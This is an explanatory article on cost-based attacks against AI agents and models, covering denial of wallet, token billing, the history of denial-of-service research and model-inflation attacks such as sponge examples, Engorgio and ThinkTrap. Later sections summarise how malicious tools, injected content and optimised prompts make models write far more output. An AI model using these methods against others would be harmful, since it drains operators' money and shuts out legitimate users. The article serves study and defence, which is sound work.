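# Attacks that drain AI agents' computing and money: are they a general class beyond denial of wallet?

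## What does an AI agent's work cost, and what is denial of wallet?

A cost-based attack on an AI system aims to make the victim use far more of some resource than the task needs. The attacker need not steal data or corrupt the system's answers. The best-known form is denial of wallet, which inflates the victim's bill for a pay-per-use service while leaving the service running. An AI agent runs a language model in a loop to choose actions, call tools and read their results. Agents are good targets for denial of wallet because one request can set off many paid steps, and text written by outsiders partly determines how many.

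Suppose a company's agent calls an outside tool to look something up. It gets the right answer and reports it, and nobody notices a problem until the invoice shows that the task cost hundreds of times the usual amount. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) produced this result in a simulator by replacing benign tools with malicious ones. The agents still completed their tasks at close to the normal rate, but in the worst case the model wrote 658 times as much text as it did with the benign tool.

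### Tokens and prices

Most language model providers charge by the token, the unit of text that models read and write. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price documentation for the Claude models, gives a rough rule that a token in English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Input and output have different rates.

Input tokens make up the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call. Apidog's *claude fable 5 pricing* includes the user's prompt, the standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and tool descriptions in this input. Tool descriptions can be long. Anthropic's browser tools, for example, add about 6,600 tokens to a request before the agent has opened a page. If the provider has recently processed the same stretch of input, it can reuse the stored work and charge a much lower rate for this cached input.

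Output tokens are everything the model writes, including the reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which the user may never see. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) lists this "thinking" at the full output rate, so even a one-word answer can be expensive if the model reasons at length first.

For a model released in November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10, $50 and $1 for the same items. Both companies charge five times as much for output as for uncached input, though OpenAI's input rates double once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. The bill is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by its rate, plus any charges not based on tokens. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 per thousand web searches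 and $0.08 for each hour an agent runs on its managed service.

### The loop, and why old text costs money again

A chatbot can answer a simple question with one call to the model, but an agent needs many calls, which are managed by a program called the host. The host sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a web page. The host carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again with the longer history. It repeats this until the model gives a final answer. Many hosts connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that specifies how hosts and tools exchange messages but lets the host decide how much of the history to keep.

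Keeping history is what makes long tasks possible, and it is also what makes them expensive. A page that the agent opened in its second step is still part of the input in its twentieth. Some hosts rebuild the history themselves and others let the model provider store it, but Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, point out that either design can carry old tool results into later paid input. If the first call contains P tokens and each round adds T more, then N calls read this many tokens in total:

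N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. To see what that means in dollars, take an agent whose first call contains 5,000 tokens. In each round the model writes 500 tokens and opens one web page of 2,500 tokens, which is Anthropic's figure for an average page, so the history grows by 3,000 tokens per round. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2:

| | 10 calls | 100 calls |
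|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 185,000 | 15,350,000 |
| Output tokens | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Bill without caching | $1.68 | $124.80 |
| Bill with caching | $0.55 | $8.03 |

Without caching, ten times as many calls cost 74 times as much. Caching lowers that ratio to about 15, so an estimate of what an attack would cost its victim depends heavily on whether it includes the cache discount. The last row assumes Anthropic's usual 25% surcharge for storing text the first time, and that each call follows the previous one within five minutes, after which the cheapest kind of cache expires.

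The sum also shows that an attacker would want to influence the number of rounds and the amount of text each round adds. Whoever controls a tool's answers, or a page the agent reads, has some influence over both. One method is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Security researchers mostly worry about prompt injection because it can turn an agent to some other task, such as leaking a file. Denial of wallet does not require the task to change, and a very long answer can add to the bill without any hidden instruction. Zhang and colleagues use "denial of wallet" for the attacker's economic objective and treat prompt injection as one way to reach it.

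### Who pays

So far, the victim has been a company that is billed for the extra work. But the payer, meaning whoever bears that cost, depends on how the model is sold.

Under pay-per-use, the operator, meaning the organisation or person that deploys the agent, pays for its work. The provider charges the account that made the calls, even if the operator's customers typed the requests. Operators often pay afterwards. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's marketplace, for example, pay only in arrears and cannot buy prepaid credits, according to Anthropic, so there is no prepaid balance to run out and stop a runaway agent.

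A flat subscription shifts the cost to the model provider, up to a cap. Yotta Labs (2026) noted that ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans included GPT-6 Astra at no extra charge, with a weekly or monthly limit on messages. An attack on such a subscriber takes up the provider's computing time and uses up messages that the subscriber wanted for something else. Usage can also move from a subscription to pay-per-use billing. EvoLink, which resells access to models, told its customers that use of Claude Fable 5 on eligible subscription plans would switch after July 12, 2026 to separately billed credits at the standard per-token rates. The subscriber would then pay for work that the subscription used to cover.

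On a free tier, the provider pays for everything, and the most a user can lose is access. An operator who runs a model on their own machines isn't billed per token. Zhou and colleagues count the cost of such a system in energy and hardware. Extra work raises the electricity bill and, if the machines are busy, slows answers for everyone who shares them.

### From denial of service to denial of wallet

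Attackers were overloading other people's computers long before language models existed. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable or too slow for its rightful users. In September 1996, a flood of bogus connection requests brought down the services of Panix, an early internet provider, for several days. Many regard this as the first such attack. It worked because Panix had a fixed capacity, which the requests used up.

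Cloud computing changed this by letting a business rent extra machines automatically when traffic rises. Its site can then survive a flood of traffic that would have overwhelmed a single server, but the business pays for every extra machine. In 2008 Christofer Hoff, a security architect at Unisys, named the resulting attack "economic denial of sustainability". In a passage that Fortaine (2010), in *OBESEUS*, copied to a mailing list for network operators, Hoff compares ordinary floods to "blunt force trauma" and the new attack to "death by a thousand cuts". In his example, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, makes legitimate-looking visits to an online shop but never buys anything, so the shop pays its cloud provider for traffic that earns it nothing. Hoff expected such attacks to be hard to detect because few businesses had systems that matched requests against completed sales, and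 cloud providers could not see inside their customers' applications.

Many readers found nothing new in this. SensePost's *EDoS is the new DDoS ?* (2009) records an early question about how the attack differed from using up the bandwidth of people who pay by the gigabyte. In a forum thread that Cohen started with *Cloud Attack* (2009), Bert Armijo gave the older example of hackers who punished companies for bad support by advertising their toll-free sales numbers as free sex lines. Subra K thought the attack most resembled click fraud, in which fake clicks run up an advertiser's costs. The important difference, in Subra K's view, was that Google and Yahoo had accepted responsibility for dealing with click fraud, while Amazon left its cloud customers to protect themselves. Hoff agreed that the attack was "not particularly new" but answered that most businesses, unlike Amazon or eBay, had no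 means of detecting it and expected their provider to do so.

Researchers then studied the problem under several names. Joseph Idziorek and colleagues studied "fraudulent resource consumption", in which an attacker runs up the costs of a cloud-hosted website's owner by sending requests that look like normal visits. Research on economic denial of sustainability also continues, and *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability* (Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack's purpose as draining the owner's funds until they can no longer afford the service and have to withdraw it.

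### The definition of denial of wallet

The term "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing, a form of cloud computing in which a developer uploads small functions and the platform runs one whenever an event triggers it. Instead of renting a machine, the developer pays only for the time the functions run. Security reports and blogs had already used the term, along with variants such as "denial of capital", but Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) gave the first academic analysis in *Denial of Wallet*. They define it as the "intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that exhausts the victim's finances through inflated usage bills.

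Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack, so they built a small serverless platform and worked out what its usage would cost on four commercial ones. A single machine running an old flooding tool, with no defences to stop it, triggered more than 130,000 function calls in an hour. Limits on the number of requests from one source reduce that kind of flood. Kelly and colleagues worried more about what they called leeches, programs that send requests slowly enough to pass for real users and continue for months. They calculated from price lists that a thousand leeches, each sending 2,000 requests an hour, would cost the victim roughly $40,000 in a month if nobody noticed.

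Another of their tests is closer to what happens with AI agents. They uploaded images of increasing size to a function that makes thumbnails. An image 540 pixels on a side took about a quarter of a second, and one 8,640 pixels on a side took almost ten seconds, about 41 times as long, for a thumbnail of the same size. The attacker in that case sends no more requests than an ordinary user, but each request costs more.

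Denial of wallet in this sense has three requirements. The victim must pay for computing by use, since extra calls add nothing to a fixed-price bill. The service must stay up, because it stops running up charges if it collapses. The victim must also bear the cost, rather than have the provider write it off. The literature based on this definition is still small. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) reports that a search combining the term with serverless computing yielded 30 records after duplicates were removed.

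Kelly and colleagues considered denial of wallet unique to serverless computing, but the literature on agents has dropped that restriction. Zhang and colleagues require only that an adversary "cheaply triggers resources billed to a victim". The attack doesn't need a flood of requests, and one legitimate task may be enough.

However, the three requirements are less stable than they look. Kelly and colleagues observed that time limits and caps on requests turn denial of wallet into denial of service, because they stop the spending but also shut out legitimate users. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about agents. The same attack can use up a session's budget and interrupt the task, or keep increasing the bill if the operator has set no budget. *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in four other countries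 told organisations to prepare for denial-of-wallet attacks and also for denial-of-tokens attacks, which use up a victim's token quota so that AI services stop when they are needed.

Network operators argued over a version of this in 2009. Roland Dobbins held that Hoff's term was superfluous, since every denial-of-service attack costs its victim money and nobody would care otherwise. Donelan (2009), in *Pros and Cons of Cloud Computing in dealing with DDoS*, replied sarcastically that the customer need only renegotiate the contract so that attack traffic no longer appears on the bill. The customer's economic problem would then pass to the provider, which would still have to deal with the same traffic. A change in the contract can therefore end a denial of wallet without removing any of the wasted work, which leaves open whether the bill is essential to this kind of attack or only one symptom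 of it.

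## What would make cost-based attacks one class?

Grouping attacks into one class is useful if learning about one helps with the others. An operator who gets an unexpected bill and one whose agent stops working may learn little from each other, even if the same trick caused both problems. Four tests help to decide whether attacks belong together: whether they share an aim, a mechanism, metrics and defences.

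The shared aim would be to make the victim use far more of some resource than the task needs. This excludes an attack that aims to steal a file and only happens to waste computing. If the attacks shared a mechanism, someone who understood how one creates extra work could predict how another does. Shared measures would allow a comparison between an attack that adds $1,000 to a bill and one that delays every answer by ten minutes. Shared defences would reduce the harm from all the attacks. A spending cap, for example, may only replace a large bill with an outage.

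Security researchers were already describing attacks in terms of cost in the 1990s, and their work gives these tests something to go on.

### Comparing costs step by step

*A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service* (Meadows, 1999) begins with the kind of flood that hit Panix. The attacker asks a server to open a connection but gives a false return address. The server replies, reserves a place in a queue and waits for a confirmation that never comes. Once the queue is full, nobody else can connect.

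Checking a digital signature takes a lot of computation, so if a server defends itself by making every caller prove who they are, an attacker can send thousands of invalid signatures and keep it busy checking them. Protocol designers compromised by making a quick, weak check first and a slow, strong one only if the caller passed. In the Photuris protocol, the server sends the caller a number called a cookie, which takes little computation to produce, and the caller has to include it in later messages. A correct cookie proves little more than that the caller can see messages sent to the address it gave, but that is enough to stop an attacker who invents addresses.

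Meadows, a researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, turned this practice into a method. The analyst lists every operation that each side performs, in order, and gives each one a cost. The "message acceptance cost" is what the recipient spends on a single message up to and including a given check. If the operations on an incoming message are V₁, V₂ and so on, and δ is the cost of one operation, then getting as far as operation j costs:

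δ′(Vⱼ) = δ(V₁) + δ(V₂) + … + δ(Vⱼ)

The "protocol engagement cost" is everything the recipient has spent by the time it has accepted a message and prepared a reply. A fake message wastes the acceptance cost up to the check it fails, or the engagement cost if it passes every check.

In 1999 Meadows compared the defender's costs with the capabilities an attacker would need, such as reading or blocking other people's messages. *A Cost-Based Framework for Analysis of Denial of Service in Networks* (Meadows, 2001) compares them with the attacker's own costs. The designer decides which pairs of costs (c, g) are acceptable, where an attacker must spend at least g to force the defender to spend c or more. The protocol is insecure if an attacker can trigger a high-cost step with trivial effort.

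Meadows tried the method on the Station-to-Station protocol, in which two parties agree on a secret key. She rated signing as "expensive", encrypting as "medium" and looking up a name as "cheap". The opening message carries no proof of identity, so anyone who can send one with a plausible return address can make the recipient compute a key and sign a reply. The closing message has a similar flaw. The recipient must check a signature, which takes a lot of computation, to find out that the message is fake, while the attacker needs at most "medium" effort to get that far.

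Few researchers adopted Meadows's method. Tritilanunt, Boyd and colleagues (2006), in *Using Coloured Petri Nets to Simulate DoS-resistant protocols*, complained that those who did had calculated the effort only for runs in which both sides follow the protocol, although an attacker need not. They also found the method's three-level scale of effort too coarse. Meadows gave signing and checking a signature the same grade, but with the widely used RSA, signing can take 100 to 1,000 times as much effort. Smith, Gonzalez-Nieto and Boyd (2006), in *Modelling Denial of Service Attacks on JFK with Meadows's Cost-Based Framework*, found one attack on a key-exchange protocol by applying the method directly, and a second only when they considered coordinated attackers.

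The bookkeeping carries over to AI agents quite well, since an analyst could count the tokens used in each step of an agent's loop. The checks carry over less well, because Meadows wanted defenders to detect fake messages with as few resources as possible, and the messages in an attack on an agent may be genuine. In the main scenario that Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker controls the answers of a service that the operator has already approved, and the answers are in the format the host expects. Checking the sender's identity would not help.

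Meadows also remarked that "denial of service, unlike authentication, is a matter of degree." No amount of spending is wrong in itself, so someone has to decide how much a task should need before anyone can say that an attack made it use too much.

### Inputs chosen to be expensive

*Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes attacks that need far fewer messages than a flood, because the attacker chooses inputs that take unusually long to process. The main target was the hash table, which many programs use to store data. A formula called a hash function assigns each item to one of many buckets, and the program later looks for the item only in that bucket. With ordinary data the buckets stay nearly empty, and storing n items takes time roughly proportional to n. But an attacker who knows the formula can pick items that all fall into the same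 bucket. The program then has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, so the total time grows with n². An agent's input bill grows in the same way if the host keeps the whole history.

Crosby and Wallach prepared about 90,000 short strings for each of two versions of the programming language Perl. The older version took 6,506 seconds, or nearly two hours, to process the strings designed for it, but less than two seconds to process those designed for the other version. Against that baseline, the amplification factor is more than 3,000. However, preparing the strings took about an hour of computing, so the victim used less than twice as much computing time as the attacker. If the attacker reused the strings against 100 servers, that hour of preparation would take up about 180 hours of the victims' computing time. The same experiment therefore gives a ratio of about 2, 180 or 3,000,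 depending on the baseline and how many times the strings are reused.

The harm also depended on what the program was for. Bro, a system that watches a network for intruders, could normally handle about 1,200 packets of this type per second but managed only 24 under attack. When Bro analysed recorded traffic, the attack caused delay. An hour of slow attack traffic took 1.6 hours to analyse instead of three minutes. When Bro watched live traffic, it fell behind and missed packets. An attack stream slower than a dial-up modem made it miss 71% of them, which Crosby and Wallach thought would be excellent preparation for a break-in. Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, slowed down less, taking 14.6 minutes instead of 10.6 to load 143,000 addresses.

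Crosby and Wallach's results are mixed on the test of shared defences. Choosing the hash function at random when the program starts prevents the attack, because the attacker can no longer predict which items will collide. Limits on size also work. The Apache web server accepts at most 100 header fields per request by default, which is too few for the n² growth in work to matter. Other researchers had proposed making clients solve a computational puzzle before a server does any work for them. Crosby and Wallach accepted this for decryption, which takes a lot of computation however well it is programmed, but thought it "out of place" where the work is heavy only because the algorithm is poor. An agent's work can be heavy for both reasons. Reading a long document once may be part of the job, while paying for it again in each of the next twenty calls is partly a consequence of how the host keeps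 its history.

MITRE's *CWE-405*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, puts slow algorithms into a larger group called asymmetric resource consumption. The group also includes network protocols that send large replies to small requests, and small compressed files that unpack to an enormous size. Each lets an adversary cause excessive resource use "without requiring the adversary to invest equivalent work or otherwise prove authorization". In one of MITRE's examples, a program reads a whole file into memory before checking whether the user may see it. The remedy is to check first, which matches Meadows's principle of putting checks that use few resources before work that uses many.

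This entry, which dates from 2006, is the closest thing to a general class in the older literature, but it has two gaps when applied to AI agents. MITRE lists consequences only for availability, which leaves out a service that stays up but overspends. The definition also mentions authorization without settling whether an approved tool or a paying customer, which has some authorization, is authorized for unlimited use. MITRE itself advises analysts to look for a more specific entry that fits.

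### Griefing and the cost ratio

Blockchain designers have quantified this asymmetry. A blockchain is a shared ledger, and some blockchains reward participants called validators, who deposit money, for keeping the ledger in order. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) defines such a system's griefing factor as N if an attacker can give up $1 to make the others lose $N. If the attack costs nothing or makes a profit, the factor is infinite.

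In Buterin's first example, validators share a fixed reward, and an attacker who controls just over half of them ignores everyone else's messages. The others then earn nothing, at no loss to the attacker. Buterin then changes the rules so that everyone's reward shrinks when messages go missing. Because the attacker now shares the loss, the griefing factor (the victims' loss divided by the attacker's) falls to between 2 and 3.

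According to *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, one advantage of the griefing factor is that a designer can calculate it from the system's rules without knowing what outside reward an attacker might expect. The paper also applies it to attacks that cause delay. On Bitcoin's Lightning Network, a payment can pass through a chain of participants, and a recipient who stops responding can lock up all the participants' funds until a time limit expires. The griefing factor increases with the length of the chain.

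A general version for attacks on AI systems would be:

cost ratio = (victim's cost under attack − victim's normal cost) ÷ attacker's cost

Suppose a task normally costs 10 cents, an attack raises this to $50.10, and the attacker spends 5 cents. The cost ratio is the added $50 divided by the attacker's 5 cents, or 1,000. The amplification factor is $50.10 divided by the normal 10 cents, or 501. If the attacker can achieve the same result for 1 cent, the cost ratio rises to 5,000 but the amplification factor stays at 501. Zhang and colleagues, for example, measure amplification by dividing all the input tokens in a session by those in its first call. This measures how much an attack inflates the victim's work, but not how much the attacker spent.

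The cost ratio is also incomplete, because it doesn't measure the size of the loss. An attacker who spends a tenth of a cent to cause a $1 loss achieves a ratio of 1,000, while one who spends $10,000 to cause a $1 million loss achieves only 100.

The ratio of the victim's loss to the attacker's spending also omits what the attacker gains. Suppose a retailer pays $1,000 to disable a rival's sales agent for a day. The rival loses $3,000, and $2,000 of that goes to the retailer. The retailer makes a profit of $1,000, even though a ratio of 3 looks harmless beside one of 1,000. Buterin's definition would make the factor infinite here, because it counts the attacker's net loss. Gains of this kind were Buterin's main concern, since validators who drive others away can collect a larger share of the rewards or prepare a cheaper attack on the whole system.

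The ratio matters most when the attacker wants only to do harm. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* gives each player a threshold, λ, and assumes the player will attack when this ratio, the griefing factor, is at least λ. A player whose λ is 50 will give up a dollar only if it costs the victim at least $50. Keeping the ratio below 50 deters that player, but not the retailer.

### One workload under four limits

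A cost ratio needs both costs in the same unit, which is easy when the victim loses money but hard when the victim loses time. Which one the victim loses can depend on its contract. *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006) describes a small website whose hosting company allows it a fixed amount of traffic per day. If an attacker uses up this quota, the company suspends the site. If there is no quota and the owner pays for traffic, the result may instead be a "financial denial-of-service".

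The same thing can happen to an agent. The numbers in this example are invented. An operator's customer-service agent processes 2 million tokens an hour, ten hours a day, five days a week. At $5 per million tokens, a day costs $100. One Monday morning, an attacker spending $1 an hour starts causing another 40 million tokens of useless work an hour, which raises total demand to 42 million. The attack continues all day. The result depends on the binding limit, which is the limit the agent reaches first.

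| Binding limit | Useless work done | Operator's bill | What customers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 million tokens | $2,100 for the day | Normal service |
| Budget of $420 a day | 80 million tokens | $420 for the day | No service after the first two hours |
| Flat-fee plan with a quota of 210 million tokens a week | 200 million tokens | The usual fee | Refusals from Monday afternoon until the next week |
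| Operator's own shared machines, which process 21 million tokens an hour | 400 million tokens, half of them overnight | Extra electricity | Answers up to ten hours late |

The delay in the last row occurs because work comes in twice as fast as the machines can process it, so a request that arrives three hours into the attack has three hours of work ahead of it. This assumes the attacker keeps starting new tasks. If the attack ran through a single agent, slow machines would also slow the attack, because the agent waits for each call to finish before making the next.

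The attacker does the same thing in all four cases, but the loss falls on different people. Without a cap, the operator loses $2,000. Under the flat-fee plan, the operator pays nothing extra, and the model provider does work that would have cost $1,000 at the pay-per-use rate. On shared machines, other users have to wait as well.

The budget can lower or raise the cost ratio, depending on how much harm the outage does. Without the budget, the attacker spends $10 to cause a loss of $2,000, a ratio of 200. With it, the attacker can stop after two hours, having spent $2, and the bill is only $320 higher than normal. If eight hours without the agent does little harm, the budget has saved the operator about $1,680. But if the outage costs $5,000 in lost sales, the total loss is $5,320 and the ratio is 2,660. In that case, the budget has made the attack both cheaper and more harmful. Handley and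 Rescorla saw a similar problem with limits on a server's connections, where a low limit makes the attacker's job easier and a high one may let the machine crash.

The harms also last for different lengths of time. Handley and Rescorla call processor time "self-renewing" because it becomes available again when the attack stops, whereas a full disk stays full until someone clears it. In the example, the machines catch up overnight and the quota returns the next week, but the $2,000 is lost unless the provider refunds it.

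This does not show that the four cases are one kind of attack. A common cause can produce different kinds of harm, as when a power cut spoils food and stops trains. The attackers' aims may also differ. All four want to cause extra work, but most would want it as a means to something else. Someone who wants to silence the agent on Monday, for example, would not achieve that with the outcome in the first row of the table, in which the customers notice nothing.

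The amount of useless work also doesn't measure the harm. The budget row has the least useless work but may have the largest loss. Tokens are a shared unit for the cause, but each kind of harm needs its own unit.

The case for a single class is better for defences. Suppose the operator cuts the useless work by a factor of 100, to 400,000 tokens an hour. The uncapped bill falls to $120 for the day, the budget no longer runs out, the weekly quota is sufficient, and the machines have plenty of spare capacity. This one change removes nearly all the harm in every row, and the operator doesn't need to know which limit the work would have reached. Changing the budget, by contrast, affects only an operator who has one. The four cases can therefore be treated as one class where the extra work arises, but not where it meets a limit.

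### Where to draw the boundary

Many writers treat a drained budget as a kind of denial of service. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches unbounded consumption, a risk listed by the security community OWASP, to a category called "Resource Exhaustion and Economic DoS". Zhang and colleagues describe denial of wallet as an economic form of denial of service. On this view, money is a finite resource like memory, and a service stops when either runs out. The example partly supports this view, because a daily budget was enough to turn the bill into an ordinary outage.

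Cost-based attacks and denial of service overlap, but neither category contains the other. Handley and Rescorla define denial of service as an attempt to prevent the victim from doing useful work. If the victim can afford the bill, an agent with no spending cap does a great deal of useless work and still completes all its useful work, so a monitor that looks for slow or failed requests would not detect the attack. Handley and Rescorla also include attacks that don't work by making the victim do too much, such as entering wrong passwords in someone else's name until the account locks, or the "ping of death", a single malformed message that crashed many computers in the 1990s.

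Another option is to define the class by cost asymmetry, as MITRE does and as Meadows's later framework suggests. The definition then applies no matter who bears the loss or which resource is drained. It also explains why these attacks matter, since an attacker who had to spend as much as the victim would usually give up.

But asymmetry is normal in AI services. A user who types one sentence and receives an hour of an agent's work has caused a very large asymmetry, and that is the service the operator sells. An attack also doesn't always need a favourable ratio. Buterin calculates that a minority of validators who go offline to hurt the rest lose at least as much as they destroy, but their victims still lose money. Asymmetry describes a weakness in a system, and MITRE's catalogue is a list of weaknesses. To identify an attack, one also needs to know that somebody is deliberately causing more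 work than the task needs.

Others would deny that cost-based attacks are a separate class. Zhang and colleagues treat denial of wallet as an attacker's objective, which prompt injection can achieve just as it can achieve file theft. MITRE labels asymmetric consumption "resultant", meaning that it typically occurs together with some other weakness. If so, defenders should fix the other weakness, and a list of cost-based attacks would only describe what can happen when they don't.

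Attacks can still be usefully grouped by their objective. Ransomware gets into computers by many routes, but people group it by what it does once inside because backups help whichever route it took. Cost-based attacks can be grouped the same way if some defences against excess work succeed however the work began.

It also matters whether the other weaknesses can be repaired. Hash tables can be, because an attacker can't predict how a randomly chosen hash function will behave. There is no equivalent repair for an agent whose job is to read outsiders' text. Even a model that never obeyed a hidden instruction would have to read a long page to find out whether it was useful, and some legitimate tasks need hundreds of steps. Handley and Rescorla made the same point about networks, where a sufficiently subtle attack is in principle impossible to distinguish from a sudden crowd of real visitors.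 They concluded that systems should withstand any overload, whether or not someone intended it.

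## How can an input make a model compute more?

Limiting how much text a user sends does not fix how much computing that text will need. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sponge Examples* that inputs of the same size can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy. Designers had concentrated on the average input, which left a gap between the average and the worst case. An attacker can search for inputs near the worst case, much as Crosby and Wallach chose strings that overloaded a hash table.

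### What varies between inputs

The length of the output usually has the largest effect on how much a model computes. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a call to a language model into two stages. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, and the computation this takes depends on the prompt's length. It then generates its output one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. The model stops when it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length set by the provider or operator. Each token depends on the text so far, so the wording of a prompt affects when the model stops.

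Hidden reasoning is output too, and its length is hard to predict. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models several kinds of problem. The models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but 21,080 on Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest about tasks with many small steps that they can check, because they try again when a check fails.

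Inputs also differ in how much of the network they activate. In many networks, a function between the layers turns negative numbers into zeros, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros makes these chips do more multiplications. Other networks have bigger shortcuts. For example, an early-exit network stops partway through its layers once it reaches a confident answer.

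Finally, requests compete for the server's memory. While the model is writing, the server stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. It also saves time by processing requests in batches, as long as all their caches fit in memory. A server with room for a million tokens could hold 1,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each, but only 30 requests of 32,768 tokens each.

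A long request also stays in memory longer. If a model writes L tokens at a steady speed, then, leaving aside the prompt's own cache, the cache grows from zero to L tokens, averaging L/2, over a time proportional to L. Memory multiplied by time therefore grows with L². An answer ten times as long costs a customer ten times as much, but its memory multiplied by time is a hundred times as large. The price per token thus understates the load that very long outputs put on a busy server.

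### Sponge examples and other early attacks

Shumailov and colleagues named their inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. They considered attackers with three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters. An interactive black-box attacker can only send queries and measure the time or energy they take. A blind attacker cannot take these measurements, so they have to reuse inputs that worked on another model.

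The black-box search used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of random inputs, keeps the ones that took the most time or energy, mixes and alters them, and repeats. It can exploit the way software splits text into tokens. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but a single typing error turns it into seven. The search also found inputs that led to longer outputs. On one English-to-German translator, the graphics chip used about 9 joules for ordinary text and 239 joules, 28 times as much, for white-box sponge examples of the same size.

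Image classifiers were affected much less, with energy use rising by 1 to 3%. They have no output to lengthen, and software usually scales every picture to the same size, so the attack could only reduce the number of zeros. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) reports similar effects from simpler images that take a fraction of the computing to find. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends the idea to spiking neural networks, which save energy by keeping most of their units inactive most of the time.

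In the best-known result, Shumailov and colleagues attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, with 50-character inputs and raised its response time from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Some translations ran to thousands of characters, which probably explains much of the delay. But the experiments took about 200,000 paid queries. An attacker would want to reuse the inputs to recover that cost, but Azure appeared to store earlier answers and return them quickly. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, notes that black-box searches for such inputs can take prohibitively long, partly because the target slows down as the search succeeds.

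Other researchers targeted the shortcuts and the stop signal directly. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with Sloth, a 2020 attack by Sanghyun Hong and colleagues that forced networks onto the path requiring the most computation. An attack on an early-exit network can only cancel the saving from stopping early, so a network that normally stops a third of the way through can become about three times as slow. Attacks on machine translators could cause larger slowdowns because they lengthened the output. TranSlowDown (2021) and NMTSloth (2022) made tiny changes to a sentence that delayed the end-of-sentence token, so the translation could run on towards its maximum length.

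### Prompts that keep a model writing

*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that these older methods fail on modern language models, which have a different architecture and cope better with misspellings, but its own results are more mixed. Sponge examples made one model, LLaMA-7B, reach its maximum length in 81% of runs, compared with 39% for ordinary prompts. On Orca, a model with further training to follow instructions, sponge examples reached the maximum in only 1% of runs.

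Engorgio is a white-box attack that uses the model's parameters to calculate how changes to a short prompt would affect the probability of the end-of-sequence token. It then adjusts the prompt to lower that probability at every position. It also favours text that the model would be likely to produce, which makes the model more likely to continue as intended. The finished prompt is typically 32 tokens long and need not make sense.

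Dong and colleagues tested Engorgio prompts on 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a chat model called Samantha averaged 314 tokens on ordinary prompts and 3,952 on Engorgio prompts, an amplification factor of 12.6. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the averages were 232 and 944, a factor of 4. The attack nearly reached the limit in both cases, so the factor mostly reflects how high the limit was. It also depends on how long the model's ordinary responses are. LLaMA-2-7B used 819 of its 1,024 tokens on ordinary prompts, so even an attack that worked every time added only a quarter.

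Randomness weakened the attack on some models. Language models pick each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When Dong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7, the share of runs in which the model StableLM reached its limit fell from 98% to 33%. Adding a readable request for a long answer raised it to 83%. These results are weak evidence about the closed models of 2026, because all 13 models tested are older than today's reasoning models and the attack requires access to a model's parameters.

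ThinkTrap doesn't need the model's parameters. It represents a 20-token prompt by a short list of numbers, converts the list into words, sends them to the model and counts the tokens in the output. It then adjusts the numbers in whichever direction gives longer outputs. Li and colleagues ran it in June and July 2025 on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They limited outputs to 4,096 tokens and counted a search as successful if the output reached roughly that limit. Four models needed a search budget of 10,000 tokens, and the others up to 100,000. The search cost about 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1.

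*ThinkTrap* reports that an attack can cut throughput, the amount of work a service completes in a given time, to 1% of normal. Li and colleagues measured the damage on their own machines and sent only limited trial queries to the commercial services mentioned in the abstract. In one test, they ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four gaming graphics cards, allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens and sent ten attack prompts a minute. Each prompt caused about four minutes of computing, so about 40 minutes of work arrived every minute. After the 80th prompt, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed. This is good evidence that one attacker sending prompts slowly can disable a small self-hosted service. Ten long answers a minute would hardly affect a large provider, which has far more machines.

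Dong and colleagues also found that small services are vulnerable, using a server they rented from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One attacker among ten users, or five among a hundred, was enough to increase everyone's delay considerably. Once the server reached ordinary requests, it processed them as quickly as before, so the extra delay came from waiting in the queue.

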